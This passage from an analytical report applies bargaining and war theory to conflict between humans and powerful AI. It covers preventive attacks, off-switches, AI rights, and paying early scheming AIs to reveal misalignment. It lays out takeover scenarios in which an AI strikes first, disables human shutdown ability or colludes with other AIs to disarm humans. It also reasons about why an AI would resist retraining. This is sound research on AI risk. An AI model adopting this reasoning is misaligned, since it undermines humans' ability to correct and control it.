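| Two periods, valued equally | 65% | 77.5% |
| Endless, each period worth 90% of the last | 17% | 39.5% |
| Endless, each period worth 99% of the last | 6% | 31% |

Humans whose chance of winning is already close to 5% have little to lose by waiting, so the danger of a preventive attack comes earlier, when they could still win but expect that they soon couldn't. How long the danger lasts depends on how far ahead they look. If they expect the worse terms and care about only two periods, they stop wanting to attack once their chance of winning drops below 65%. If they value each period 90% as much as the one before, they want to attack until it drops below 17%. A government that worries about its citizens' grandchildren may therefore be more likely to attack than one that thinks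 only about the next election.

### Sudden jumps and steady growth

Goldstein expects power to shift towards AI for three reasons. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. They also sometimes gain an ability suddenly, doing well on a task that slightly smaller systems could hardly do. And AI systems may increasingly help to build better ones, so each improvement speeds up the next. He considers sudden jumps more dangerous than steady growth, because two sides can often keep bargaining during a gradual change.

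Suppose that humans have a 60% chance of winning, that they value each period at 90% of the one before, and that the AI power makes all the offers. If their chance is about to drop straight to 5%, they attack. If it falls by five points a period, fighting now is worth 4.8 times one period's resources to them. Fighting next period would be worth 4.4 times, or 3.96 times when valued today. The AI power can make up the difference by leaving them 84% of this period's resources. But if their chance falls by ten points a period, they would need 120% of this period's resources, which is more than exists. The fastest steady decline they would accept from 60% is about seven points a period.

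If humans' chance of winning a war declines slowly, peace holds but their share still shrinks. When their chance has fallen to 10%, the AI power needs to leave them only 44%, and once the decline ends at 5%, they get 4%.

An unexpected jump in AI power can't provoke an attack beforehand, but fear of a jump can. Suppose humans' chance of winning a war stays at 60% unless a breakthrough cuts it to 5%. Under the same assumptions, humans would attack if they thought a breakthrough in the next period was more than about 13% likely, so they might start a war over a breakthrough that would never have happened.

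Goldstein's evidence for sudden jumps comes from test scores, which can rise sharply without a similar rise in the odds of winning a war. An AI system that suddenly learned to design better weapons would still need time to build them. Its odds could change much faster if it instead learned to hack existing weapons or power grids.

He proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. Slower growth would make each loss easier to compensate. It would also give humans more time to strengthen themselves, find allies or reach an agreement, which is one reason the political scientist Jack Levy considers slow shifts in power safer. But with several AI powers, somebody would have to enforce the limit on all of them, because any power that evaded it could overtake the others.

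### Concessions that add to AI power

Sometimes a concession makes the other side stronger. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to stay away. Humans could fall into the same trap if they secured peace by giving AIs chip factories or power stations.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, for example, over a right for AI systems to improve themselves, because even a limited right would shift some power to them. Human power to switch AI systems off raises the same difficulty.

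A limited shift may be tolerable, however. Fearon showed in 1996 that two sides can bargain peacefully over something that affects their future power if each small concession changes the odds only slightly. The declining side gives ground a little at a time, and it never loses enough at once to prefer war. Powell extended this result to wars that destroy a fixed fraction of the resources. For very patient sides, a single concession makes war certain only if it shifts the odds by more than

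d/(1 − d)

If d is 0.2, that is 25 percentage points. Humans could therefore grant AI limited rights to improve itself without making war inevitable, as long as no single step was too large and humans could tell how large each step would be.

### The advantage of striking first

Power can also shift because one side chooses to wait. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that a side that doesn't strike first leaves the advantage of striking first to its opponent, which has the same effect as a large and rapid shift in power.

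Suppose an AI power would win 80% of the time if it struck first, perhaps by disabling human communications, but only 50% of the time if humans struck first by cutting the electricity to its data centres. With d at 0.2, the AI power expects 64% of the resources from striking first, and humans expect 40%. These shares add up to 104%, so no division would make both sides prefer to wait.

Baliga and Sjöström call an attack of this kind preemptive because the attacker fears an immediate strike, whereas the attacker in a preventive war fears a longer-term decline. Goldstein notes that a rising side that expects a preventive attack may strike preemptively. An AI power might do so even if it would have been content to keep bargaining.

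### Past shifts in power

In 1981, Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia's rise. Goldstein cites both cases and Levy's list of sudden shifts in power that made war more likely, including Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904. These examples show that leaders sometimes attack to stop a rival's rise, but not how often, because a list of conflicts leaves out the shifts that passed peacefully.

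The shift in power during the early Cold War passed without a preventive war. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States might have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war. Powell thinks he was considering an attack on the Soviet Union before it acquired a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States kept paying for deterrence and never attacked.

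How long wars last is some indirect evidence for commitment problems. According to figures Powell cites, 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only 13 lasted three years or more. Civil wars tend to last much longer. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

After several years of fighting, each side should know fairly well how strong the other is, so uncertainty seems a poor explanation for continued fighting. But a government that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise rebels a lasting share of the country's wealth, and the rebels, knowing this, may keep fighting. Humans could be in a similar position if they were asked to disarm. This argument doesn't show how often a shift in power starts a war or how likely a preventive attack on AI would be.

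### Halting the transition

Humans could also stop a rising AI power without a war if they were still able to halt its development. In Mohseni's two-period model, humans and AI first reach an agreement. Humans can then halt the transition and keep that agreement, or let AI become more capable and bargain again. They halt if they expect to get less from the later agreement.

Suppose the first agreement gives each side 10. If the transition continues, there will be 100 to divide, but AI will be strong enough to leave humans only 5. Humans therefore halt the transition and keep their 10, even though both sides would have preferred to continue it and split the 100 into 20 for humans and 80 for AI. Halting gives up 80 units of growth, though it destroys nothing that already exists.

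Mohseni proves that if AI could make a binding promise about humans' later share, humans would halt only when no later division could make one side better off without hurting the other. In the example, AI would promise them 20 and they would let it continue. Without a binding promise, humans have more reason to halt if AI will need them less, have more bargaining power or be able to hurt them more if talks fail.

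Humans would have to secure the promise while they still had leverage, because its terms would depend on bargaining power. Humans who can still halt AI can refuse any offer below 10. If they wait until they can no longer halt it, AI has no reason to offer more than 5. A binding device built then would only make the bad terms permanent.

Even a device built in time might not last, because it would have to restrain an AI that could eventually outthink whoever enforces the device. Mohseni argues that once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself. Humans then depend on what the other AI cares about or on how well the constraint works. If the original AI already cares enough about humans, they can let that AI continue without a device.

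Both solutions would be harder with several AI powers, because halting one might let another take the lead, and a promise from one wouldn't bind the others.

### How a rising power could reassure others

States face a version of this problem too. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals who feared it would soon have AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such rivals would be to attack first.

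Patell and Guest identify two main difficulties with US reassurances. A reassurance that is believable today may not restrain the United States once it is far stronger, because penalties that seem large now may seem trivial by then. US intentions may also change, because new leaders take over or because the prospect of dominance changes what current leaders want.

Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the rising state would lose 8 in a preventive attack. If it is restrained, it would pay up to 8 to prevent the attack. If it is aggressive, it would pay up to 58, because it would also gain 50 by exploiting its later dominance. Rivals therefore learn nothing from any payment a restrained state would be willing to make, since an aggressive state would make it too. Spreading the payments over many years makes no difference, because the state still pays them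 whether or not it keeps its word.

A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise is more useful. In this example, the penalty would have to be greater than 50. Public promises create such a penalty by putting a state's reputation at risk, but a dominant state might not care much about its reputation. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead keep some of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

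The most ambitious measures would make an attack impossible or automatically punish it. A state could build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked, or a switch that cuts power to its own military data centres if it strikes first. Rivals would have to be confident that it couldn't trick these systems and that it wasn't hiding weapons or AI systems that lacked the same constraints. AI systems that refused to help with an attack would also have to refuse to help build successors that would help with one. These measures are still speculative, and Patell and Guest doubt that the United States would accept the most extreme ones today.

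But partial reassurance can be enough to prevent a war. If a rival would lose 4 units by attacking and 10 by being dominated later, it will attack only if it thinks domination is more than 40% likely. Measures that lower its estimate from 50% to 35% would therefore prevent the attack.

### What carries over to AI powers

Humans could use some of the same measures with a rising AI power, and partial reassurance might again be enough. Humans might be willing to wait with only a modest safeguard if they weren't sure that the AI power would become dominant, or that it would want to dispossess them.

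Penalties would probably be harder to keep large enough to deter an AI power from breaking its promises. If it deposited half of its resources with someone else and then grew a hundredfold, it would risk losing only about half a percent of what it had. The deposit would have to grow too, or be something the AI power couldn't replace. It would also need to be somewhere safe, since an AI power that could defeat humans could probably take back anything they held.

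A rival AI power might be able to hold the deposited chips. If their owner attacked humans, the rival would have a reason to seize or destroy the chips, because that would weaken a competitor. But it might also invent a violation to keep them. And if the two powers could agree to divide what humans had, the rival could return the chips and take its share.

AI powers may also change their goals when they retrain or replace their systems. The system that made a promise might no longer exist when humans needed it kept. In principle, an AI power could fix its goals more firmly than a government can bind its successors. But Patell and Guest warn that locking in the behaviour of AI systems could make their mistakes harder to correct and might lock in bad principles as well as good ones.

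Other measures depend on human institutions, and an AI power may have no equivalent. For example, Congress could insist on approving a first strike, or a president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Humans who will never catch up also need a promise that lasts indefinitely, whereas a rival state that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

### Keeping a war limited

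Even at war, two sides may want to spare cities or avoid certain weapons. Goldstein considers agreeing to such limits a second kind of commitment problem. He illustrates it with a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating, but each wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. The AI side's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
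|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **AI fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the AI side expects humans to respect limits, it gets 0.4 by doing the same and 0.3 by fighting a total war. If it expects them to fight a total war, it gets 0 by respecting limits and 0.1 by fighting one too. Humans face the same payoffs, so each side will respect limits only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

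The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve problems like this with focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone. For example, if players win a prize for choosing the same positive whole number without communicating, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline can serve as a focal point, because an army that stops there is more clearly done advancing than one that halts halfway across a plain.

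Schelling thought a limit works better if both sides can break it in similar ways, since each then has something to lose. In 1962, Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence, argued that American forces should aim at an enemy's military rather than its civilians, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities.

An AI side might have no cities or civilians of its own, and germs wouldn't harm it. Goldstein therefore expects humans and AI to have few focal points. Humans may have nothing comparable to offer the AI side in return for sparing their civilians. Even attacking the AI side's computers could kill many people if its data centres were inside human cities.

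He suggests several ways to make the sides more alike. Designers could separate civilian AI systems from military ones or give AI systems physical bodies. Humans could grant AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could focus on its borders. Another proposal, made by the physicist Leo Szilard in 1955, is that states publish price lists for the damage they would do in return for an attack. A list for humans and AI might match each human city with a particular group of data centres.

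Szilard's idea suggests that the two sides don't have to be very similar, as long as each can destroy something the other values. But humans who couldn't reach the data centres would have nothing to put on their list. Suppose the AI side got 0.4 from a total war and 0.3 from a limited one, whatever humans did. It would then choose total war, and no focal point would change that. Goldstein's remedies are better suited to the roughly human-level AI he writes about than to AI powers that humans can barely hurt.

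Powell thinks a stag hunt is at best a weak explanation for costly fighting, because it doesn't explain why the sides would end up with an outcome they both dislike. The sides could talk first, but a promise of restraint would prove little. In Goldstein's game, a side that plans total war gets 0.3 if its opponent holds back and only 0.1 otherwise, so it too would promise restraint.

The sides may also be less willing to start a war they cannot limit. If a war would destroy half of everything instead of a fifth, humans who cared about only two periods would never launch a preventive attack, even if they were certain to win. If they instead valued each period 90% as much as the one before and expected only their war payoff in later periods, the threshold would rise from 17% to 24.5%.

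AI powers would find it easier to limit wars among themselves because they would all have data centres to protect, but that might not help humans. In the Korean War, China and the United States avoided attacking each other's territory and kept the fighting in Korea. AI powers could likewise agree to spare one another's data centres and fight where humans live.

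## Human power to shut down or retrain AI systems

Humans can switch off today's AI systems or retrain them to pursue different goals, a power no state has over a rival. While this power works, it is probably the most important leverage humans have. It also makes bargaining harder, because an AI system has little reason to accept a share of anything if humans can delete it the next day.

Humans could promise not to use this power, but they would constantly be tempted to break the promise. Under current law, an AI system is the property of whoever made it, and the owner may modify or destroy it at will. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that companies will want to replace even a partly misaligned system. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, a replacement with an 80% overlap is worth much more to the company. The company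 gets the benefit of the replacement, while most of the risk that the old system will fight back falls on everyone else.

Humans could instead completely give up the power to shut down or retrain an AI system, for instance by letting it run on computers they can't reach. It might keep sharing resources with them as promised, but they would have lost their main way to punish it if it stopped.

### A bargain over future power

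Goldstein argues that bargaining over an off-switch means bargaining over a shift in power, because AI systems that accept a switch agree to become weaker, as do humans who give one up. He compares the switch to the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967. Whoever held this high ground would have a decisive military advantage, so neither side could safely let the other have it.

Suppose humans would win a war 60% of the time with a working switch and 20% of the time without one, and that war would destroy a fifth of all resources. With the switch, humans can count on at least 48% of the resources in every period. If they value each period at 90% of the one before, that is worth 4.8 times one period's resources. Without the switch, the AI side could get 64% by fighting, so it could credibly promise humans at most 36% in later periods. Even if it gave humans everything in the period when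 they surrendered the switch, their total would be worth only 4.24, so no transfer would be large enough to compensate them. An AI side not already subject to a switch would refuse one for the same reason, since it would give up 6.4 for at most 5.68.

The failure to trade the switch does not by itself cause a war. The AI side could accept humans keeping the switch as long as it received at least 32%, which is what it could expect from fighting. But it would have to believe that humans would keep giving it at least that share and would not use the switch.

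### Salami tactics

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) gives the general theory of such bargains. In its model, two states divide territory, and each state's share in one period determines its chance of winning a war in the next. In every period, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps all the territory.

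Suppose one state makes offers to another over how to divide a territory. Each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, both value each period at 90% of the one before, and a war would cost the state receiving the offers twice what the whole territory yields in a period. By Fearon's formula, the proposing state can then take another 2% of the territory every period without provoking a war. If it starts with half, the other state disappears after 25 periods. If territory had no effect on military strength, the proposer would take 20% at once and then stop. So when a concession also weakens a state, it gives up less at a time, but the demands may never end. Fearon, following Schelling, calls this salami tactics.

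If losing a little land hardly changes a state's chance of winning a war, the concessions end in a stable division. If it changes that chance a lot, a state that starts out clearly smaller concedes all or nearly all of its land without a war.

War can break out in this model if a small concession sharply raises the recipient's odds of winning. Fearon imagines two capitals with a river halfway between them, where an army that gains a foothold on the far bank can overrun the other side. Suppose one state has become stronger and would rather fight than keep the present border. A little more land would satisfy it, but that land lies across the river and the state can't credibly promise to stop there, so the other state fights rather than give up the land.

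Humans might lose their power to shut down or retrain AI systems gradually or all at once. They could agree to require a court order for each shutdown, then exempt some systems from shutdown, then exempt whole data centres. Each step might be too small to be worth a fight. But humans may have no small concession to offer if a switch that covers every copy of a system is decisive and one that covers only most of them is worth much less.

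With retraining, humans may be the side that gains power in small steps. Developers update their systems often, and an AI system might not find any one update worth resisting, even if a year of updates would replace its goals.

### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein ask whether the law could make peace more attractive. In their game, an AI side and a human side each choose to attack the other or ignore it. A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control, so what a company considers routine maintenance can count as an attack. A side that attacks tries to disempower the other permanently, because a weaker attack would invite retaliation.

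| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI side face a prisoner's dilemma, like two AI powers deciding whether to keep a truce. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they end up with a combined payoff of 2,000 instead of the 6,000 they would get if neither attacked. Threats of punishment don't deter the AI side, because it already expects humans to destroy it if they can.

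The game's result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a surprise attack leaves the attacker better off than peace would. They accept that the real situation could be a different game, such as a stag hunt, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The game therefore shows what would follow if their assumption were true, but it doesn't establish that the assumption is true.

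### A right not to be shut down

An obvious remedy is a legal right that protects AI systems from shutdown, deletion and changes to their goals, though owners could still make the systems work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI side that obeys under these conditions gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI side would get only 1,000 by attacking, so it now does better by obeying. Humans also do better by exploiting the AI side than by leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000.

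This keeps the peace only while humans exploit the AI side. If humans became kinder and let it pursue its own goals, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them.

The arrangement is also fragile. The AI side must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so they need more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack brought the attacker 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the two sides would have only 3,999 to share, and no version of the right could prevent an attack.

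Humans could also repeal the right. Changing the law takes time, which makes the right somewhat credible in the short run. But humans lose whatever the AI side gains from it, so they would always have a reason to repeal it, and that reason would be stronger if they expected AI to become more powerful. An AI side that foresaw the repeal would want to attack before it happened.

### Contracts and property

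Salib and Goldstein prefer rights that can make both sides richer: the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract promising not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each side would gain a little from every deal, and an attack would end all future deals.

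A simple extension of their game shows how this could work, although the trade figures are only illustrative. Suppose trade brings each side 300 a year, and both value each year at 90% of the one before. A lasting peace is then worth 6,000 to each side, half of it from trade. That is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, so each side holds back if it is sure the other will. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. With these numbers, each side holds back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

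Property rights also give an AI system something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it from fraud or violence.

A state that destroys its trading partner loses the trade, but humans who retrain an AI system may get a worker they like better. Suppose a system does work worth 100 a year and humans pay it 40 in computing power, so they gain 60. If a retrained version would do work worth 80 without pay, retraining gains them another 20. Giving the new version the same right to be paid wouldn't remove this incentive, because a system that wanted what humans wanted might hand its wages back. Trade protects an AI system from retraining only if its work, after humans have paid for it, is worth more to them than the work of a more obedient replacement.

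Like Goldstein's analysis of war, this argument covers only AI of roughly human-level power. Salib and Goldstein accept that much stronger systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in attacking them. But they think comparative advantage could keep humans useful for longer than many people expect. Mohseni replies that the right to trade restrains an AI only while it gains more from further trade than from breaking its agreements, and that the gains from trade with humans fall to zero once the AI no longer depends on them. So contract and property rights could help while humans and AI still need something from each other, but they can't by themselves protect humans afterwards.

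### Promises to a system that may change

Retraining an AI system can remove the party that would object to a broken promise. The retrained system might know about the broken promise and not care, because it no longer wants what humans had promised. When a state breaks a treaty, by contrast, the other state can still complain, retaliate and warn others.

Retraining also makes it unclear what humans owe. If they promise an AI system a tenth of some future income to spend on its goals and then retrain it to share human goals, they could pay the whole sum and get all the benefit themselves. To prevent this, the agreement would have to refer to the goals the system had when it agreed, and somebody would have to keep a reliable record of them.

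Retraining can also undermine the system's promises, since the new version may not keep the ones the old version made. If humans retrained it for an unrelated reason, any promises broken as a result would be their own fault.

But training might also make AI promises more credible than any treaty. Humans can't make a foreign government want to keep its word, but they might be able to train an AI system to honour a particular agreement. This would help only the humans, who would have less reason to give the system anything in return if it was certain to cooperate whatever happened.

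### Paying a system for its help

*Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, avoids some of these problems by paying for what a system wants instead of promising to keep it running. A schemer is an AI system that secretly has its own goals and acts strategically to protect them. The proposal concerns early schemers, which have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future.

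Such a system is in a weak position because more capable systems, which may not share its goals, will soon replace it. It can negotiate with humans but not with a successor that doesn't exist yet. It might agree to show humans how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. In return, the AI company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests, since the system can't make legal contracts itself. Most of the money would stay invested until society was stable and humans had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

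How much humans must offer an AI system depends on how much it trusts them. Suppose the system cares only about its expected share of future resources, and refusing the offer would give it a 1% chance of getting everything. If it thinks humans are 50% likely to keep their promise, an offer of 2% is enough. If it thinks they are only 10% likely to, they must offer 10%. A later system with a 30% chance of taking over would want 60% even if it thought humans were 50% likely to keep their promise. Humans can therefore make up for some distrust by offering more, but only if they deal with the system early. Redwood Research adds that an implausibly large offer may be hard to believe.

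The foundation gives the system some protection because, once the company has handed over the money, the system no longer has to trust the company to pay. The deal can also work after a shutdown if the system cares about something in the outside world, such as animal welfare. If it cares mainly about its own existence, the trustees would have to run it again later to keep the deal.

Such deals still depend heavily on trust. Redwood Research concedes that it may be hard to bind the trustees legally, because the law wasn't designed for AI clients, so it wants trustees who care about the task. The system must also trust whoever decides, perhaps years later, whether it earned the money. Even negotiating is risky for the system, because admitting that it is misaligned gives humans a reason to retrain it, and it will normally forget the conversation while they remember it. Redwood Research therefore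 suggests that companies promise to compensate systems that reveal their misalignment, and give them technical guarantees of privacy during the talks.

The system also has to believe the offer is real. Redwood Research prefers to make a system remember a deal by training it on documents about the deal. But developers can use the same technique to teach it things that aren't true, and a system that knows this has reason to doubt what it remembers. Honesty towards AI systems is therefore useful even to humans who care nothing for them, because each deception makes later offers less believable. Small deals that developers fulfil immediately could help build a good record.

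Delaying payment gives the system a reason to keep cooperating even when nobody can check what it does, because it will be paid only if humans stay in control. The more it expects humans to pay, the stronger that reason is.

Developers could also promise to preserve a retired system's weights, the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. A shutdown would then be reversible, and trustees could consult the original system about its goals even if the company had since retrained it. Storing the weights costs much less than running the system, so this promise is easier to believe than a promise never to shut it down. But a system that wanted to achieve something in the world would still have to trust humans to run it again or pursue its goals for it, since stored weights do nothing on their own. Somebody would also have to keep the files for as long as the promise was meant to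 last.

### Once AI powers are out of reach

When humans can no longer shut down or retrain an AI power, it doesn't need them to promise not to. This removes half of the commitment problem but makes the other half worse, because the AI power can break its own promises to humans more safely.

The period just before humans lose the ability to shut down AI may be more dangerous. Humans who are about to lose the off switch have a reason to use it while it still works. In Mohseni's model, they halt AI to avoid a worse bargain later. An AI power that expects humans to do this has a reason to disable the switch first.

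Even after humans lose the ability to shut an AI power down, it may worry that they will regain it, perhaps with a rival's help. Suppose it values human holdings at 1 and would lose 2 by taking them, so it would normally leave humans alone. If there is also a 1% chance that humans will one day shut it down, and it would lose 300 if they did, removing that risk is worth another 3. Attacking would then gain it 4 in total and lose it 2, making the attack worthwhile. Growing stronger doesn't necessarily solve this, because a stronger power has more to lose. If the risk halved each time its possessions doubled, its reason to disarm humans would stay just as strong.

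The AI power could disarm humans without taking everything they had. It might lose only 0.5 in seizing the data centres and chip factories that humans would need to threaten it again. Humans might keep their homes and farms, but they would lose their best means of defending them.

Rivalry between AI powers could, for a while, protect humans' ability to shut them down. Each power would like humans to be able to shut down its rivals, as long as they couldn't shut it down too. But if humans could shut down all of them, the powers would have a common interest in removing that ability. They might agree on this more easily than on how to divide human holdings, because protecting one power from shutdown doesn't make another less safe. They might still disagree about who should do the work. If the work took 5 units of resources and success were worth 3 units to each of three powers, none would do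 it alone, but all would gain if they contributed equally.

Humans could reduce an AI power's incentive to disarm them by making their threat less severe. Suppose they could only pause the AI power, leaving its goals and weights intact, and it would lose 30 from a pause instead of 300. Removing a 1% risk of that would be worth only 0.3, so in the earlier example it would gain 1.3 from an attack and lose 2, and would leave humans alone. But humans would have a weaker threat to bargain with, and the approach would work only if the AI power believed they would end the pause.

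## Human refusal of subordinate terms

Humans might refuse to live under an AI power at all, even if it could prove its strength, make promises they trusted, and offer a deal that left them better off than a war would. This kind of refusal is hard to fit into the bargaining model, which assumes that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of another.

### Goods that people cannot split or will not trade

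Some goods are indivisible, like a throne, and Fearon suggests that abortion might be a similar case in domestic politics. A sacred value is something that people refuse to trade for any material payment, even if they could easily divide it. A throne need not be sacred, since a prince might happily sell his claim to it. The West Bank could be divided, but many Israeli settlers hold it sacred and think it forbidden to give up any part of it.

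Self-rule seems the human good most likely to cause this sort of trouble with AI powers. Only one side can have final authority over a given question, so that authority is indivisible, like a throne. But the two sides could divide the questions between them. Humans could keep control of schools and courts while an AI power ran the electricity grid. Britain had a similar arrangement in India, where hundreds of princes kept their thrones and governed their own states while the British controlled their foreign relations.

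Land that people consider holy, or where they have buried their dead, is easy to divide on a map but hard for them to replace. A dispute over such a place requires both sides to want it, and an AI power would have little reason to insist on Jerusalem, for example, because it could usually find sunlight and copper elsewhere.

People may also care about ranking above machines, and both sides can't be on top. However, an AI power that cared only about resources might not mind which side people thought was on top. It could let humans keep their flags, titles and formal right to give orders, and lose almost nothing. The danger is that humans would accept these things in place of real control, as some of the Indian princes arguably did.

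### Side payments and lotteries

Two sides disputing an indivisible good can compensate the side that goes without it, take turns with it, or link the dispute to another one. Fearon therefore thought that when states treat an issue as indivisible, the cause is usually their domestic politics, not the issue itself. Powell cites two other political scientists on how territory comes to seem indivisible. Stacie Goddard argues that it results from how the two sides justify their claims, and Ron Hassner argues that it happens as a dispute drags on.

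Powell proposes drawing lots for such a good instead of fighting over it. Suppose the prize is control over human affairs, worth 1 to each side, and the AI side has a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of its value. War is worth 0.855 to the AI side and 0.045 to humans. A draw with the same odds is worth 0.95 and 0.05, so both sides should prefer it. But the loser gets nothing by accepting the result, and could still expect 0.855 (if it is the AI side) or 0.045 (if it is humans) from fighting. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't then go to court.

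The calculation also assumes that people care only about who ends up in control and what a war would destroy. Many people would find it worse to hand over control after losing the draw than to lose it in a fight. If handing it over is worse by an amount c, the draw is worth 0.05 − 0.95c to humans. That is less than the 0.045 they expect from a war if c is above about 0.005, so even a slight sense of humiliation would make them prefer to fight.

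If humans also counted their own deaths, they would have to feel much more humiliated to refuse the terms. Suppose they value their losses in a war at 0.2, as they might in Fearon's version of the model. War is then worth −0.15 to them, and c would have to be above 0.21, about forty times the earlier threshold.

### Experiments with Israelis and Palestinians

An offer of money to compensate people for giving up something sacred may insult them. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

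All the participants opposed the compromises, but some opposed them no matter how much their own people would gain. Ginges and colleagues call these people moral absolutists. They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees. The absolutist settlers thought it was never permissible to give up part of the Land of Israel.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version shown to some of the settlers, Israel gave up 99% of the West Bank and took in no Palestinian refugees. The second version added a material benefit, a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, the Palestinians instead gave up their claim to a right of return, which they held sacred. This changed little in practice, because the basic deal already let no refugees return to Israel.

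The material benefit softened the opposition of people who merely disliked the compromise, as bargaining theory predicts. But it made absolutists angrier and increased their support for violence against the deal. This also happened when the benefit was peace and prosperity rather than money, as in another deal offered to the settlers. An AI power would offer humans something similar in return for their submission, so more comfortable terms might make some people resist harder.

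Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among absolutist students, they cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell to a quarter of what they had been. Among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half. (Halving the odds does not quite halve the number of people. If 20% of the students had been intensely angry about the basic deal, between 11% and 12% would have been after the concession.)

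These concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so they probably mattered as gestures rather than as evidence of the other side's plans. Leaders made similar demands. In 2006, for example, Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 before any negotiation over the right of return.

The participants responded to imaginary deals and faced no consequences for refusing. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, had found that people gave up supposedly sacred commitments fairly easily, which led some researchers to call such values "pseudosacred". The settlers and refugees had far more at stake than the students, but none of them had to choose between the deal and a war they were almost certain to lose.

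Sacred values don't have to be old or religious. In The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran reports that material offers backfired in the dispute over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. Human control over AI might become sacred too if a long dispute turned it from a safety measure into a matter of principle. But *Reframing Sacred Values*, which draws on surveys of Israelis and Palestinians and interviews with their leaders, suggests that changing how the two sides describe an issue can help them get past such refusals. An AI power that understood people well might be very good at this.

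### Unfair offers from people and machines

People also turn down money when they think a division is unfair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People who cared only about money would accept any offer, but real players reject about half of offers worth around a fifth of the total. The largest human share in this report's opening example is 14.5%, which is less than a fifth.

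In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 participants while showing each of them ten offers from human partners and ten from a computer on how to split $10. The researchers had secretly fixed the offers so that both sets were the same. Half were even splits, and the rest gave the participant between $1 and $3.

Participants accepted every even split, but they rejected offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a part of the brain associated with anger and disgust. Participants played each partner only once, and the other partners never learned what they had decided, so participants had no reputation to protect. Sechser's explanation for why weak states refuse strong ones is that they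 are protecting their reputations.

Later results also suggest that people tolerate unfairness from a machine more readily than from a person, though many still refuse. TechRound, a technology news site, reports on a game in which participants could accept $0.10 or get nothing. When the offer supposedly came from an AI, 49.2% accepted it, compared with 37.5% when it came from a person.

People don't always treat machines better than they treat humans. In a large online experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), people became less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people considered it just as appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model acting on somebody's behalf as to reject one from a human.

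Participants in Sanfey's experiment had little reason to feel insulted by the computer, which had no goals and would keep nothing. An AI power would have its own goals and keep what it took, so people might react to it more as they do to an unfair person. People also seem more willing to accept unfair offers from an AI agent when its earnings may go to another human, and an AI power's would not.

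The stakes would be much higher with an AI power, however, and the encyclopaedia entry *Ultimatum game* cites research from 2018 in which people rejected unfair offers less often as the sum grew. Rejecting an unfair offer in the game also punishes the proposer, who loses more than the responder does, whereas humans who refused an AI power's terms might hurt mainly themselves. But this wouldn't stop everyone. In a variant called the impunity game, the proposer keeps his share whatever the responder does, and about 40% of people have still refused unfair offers.

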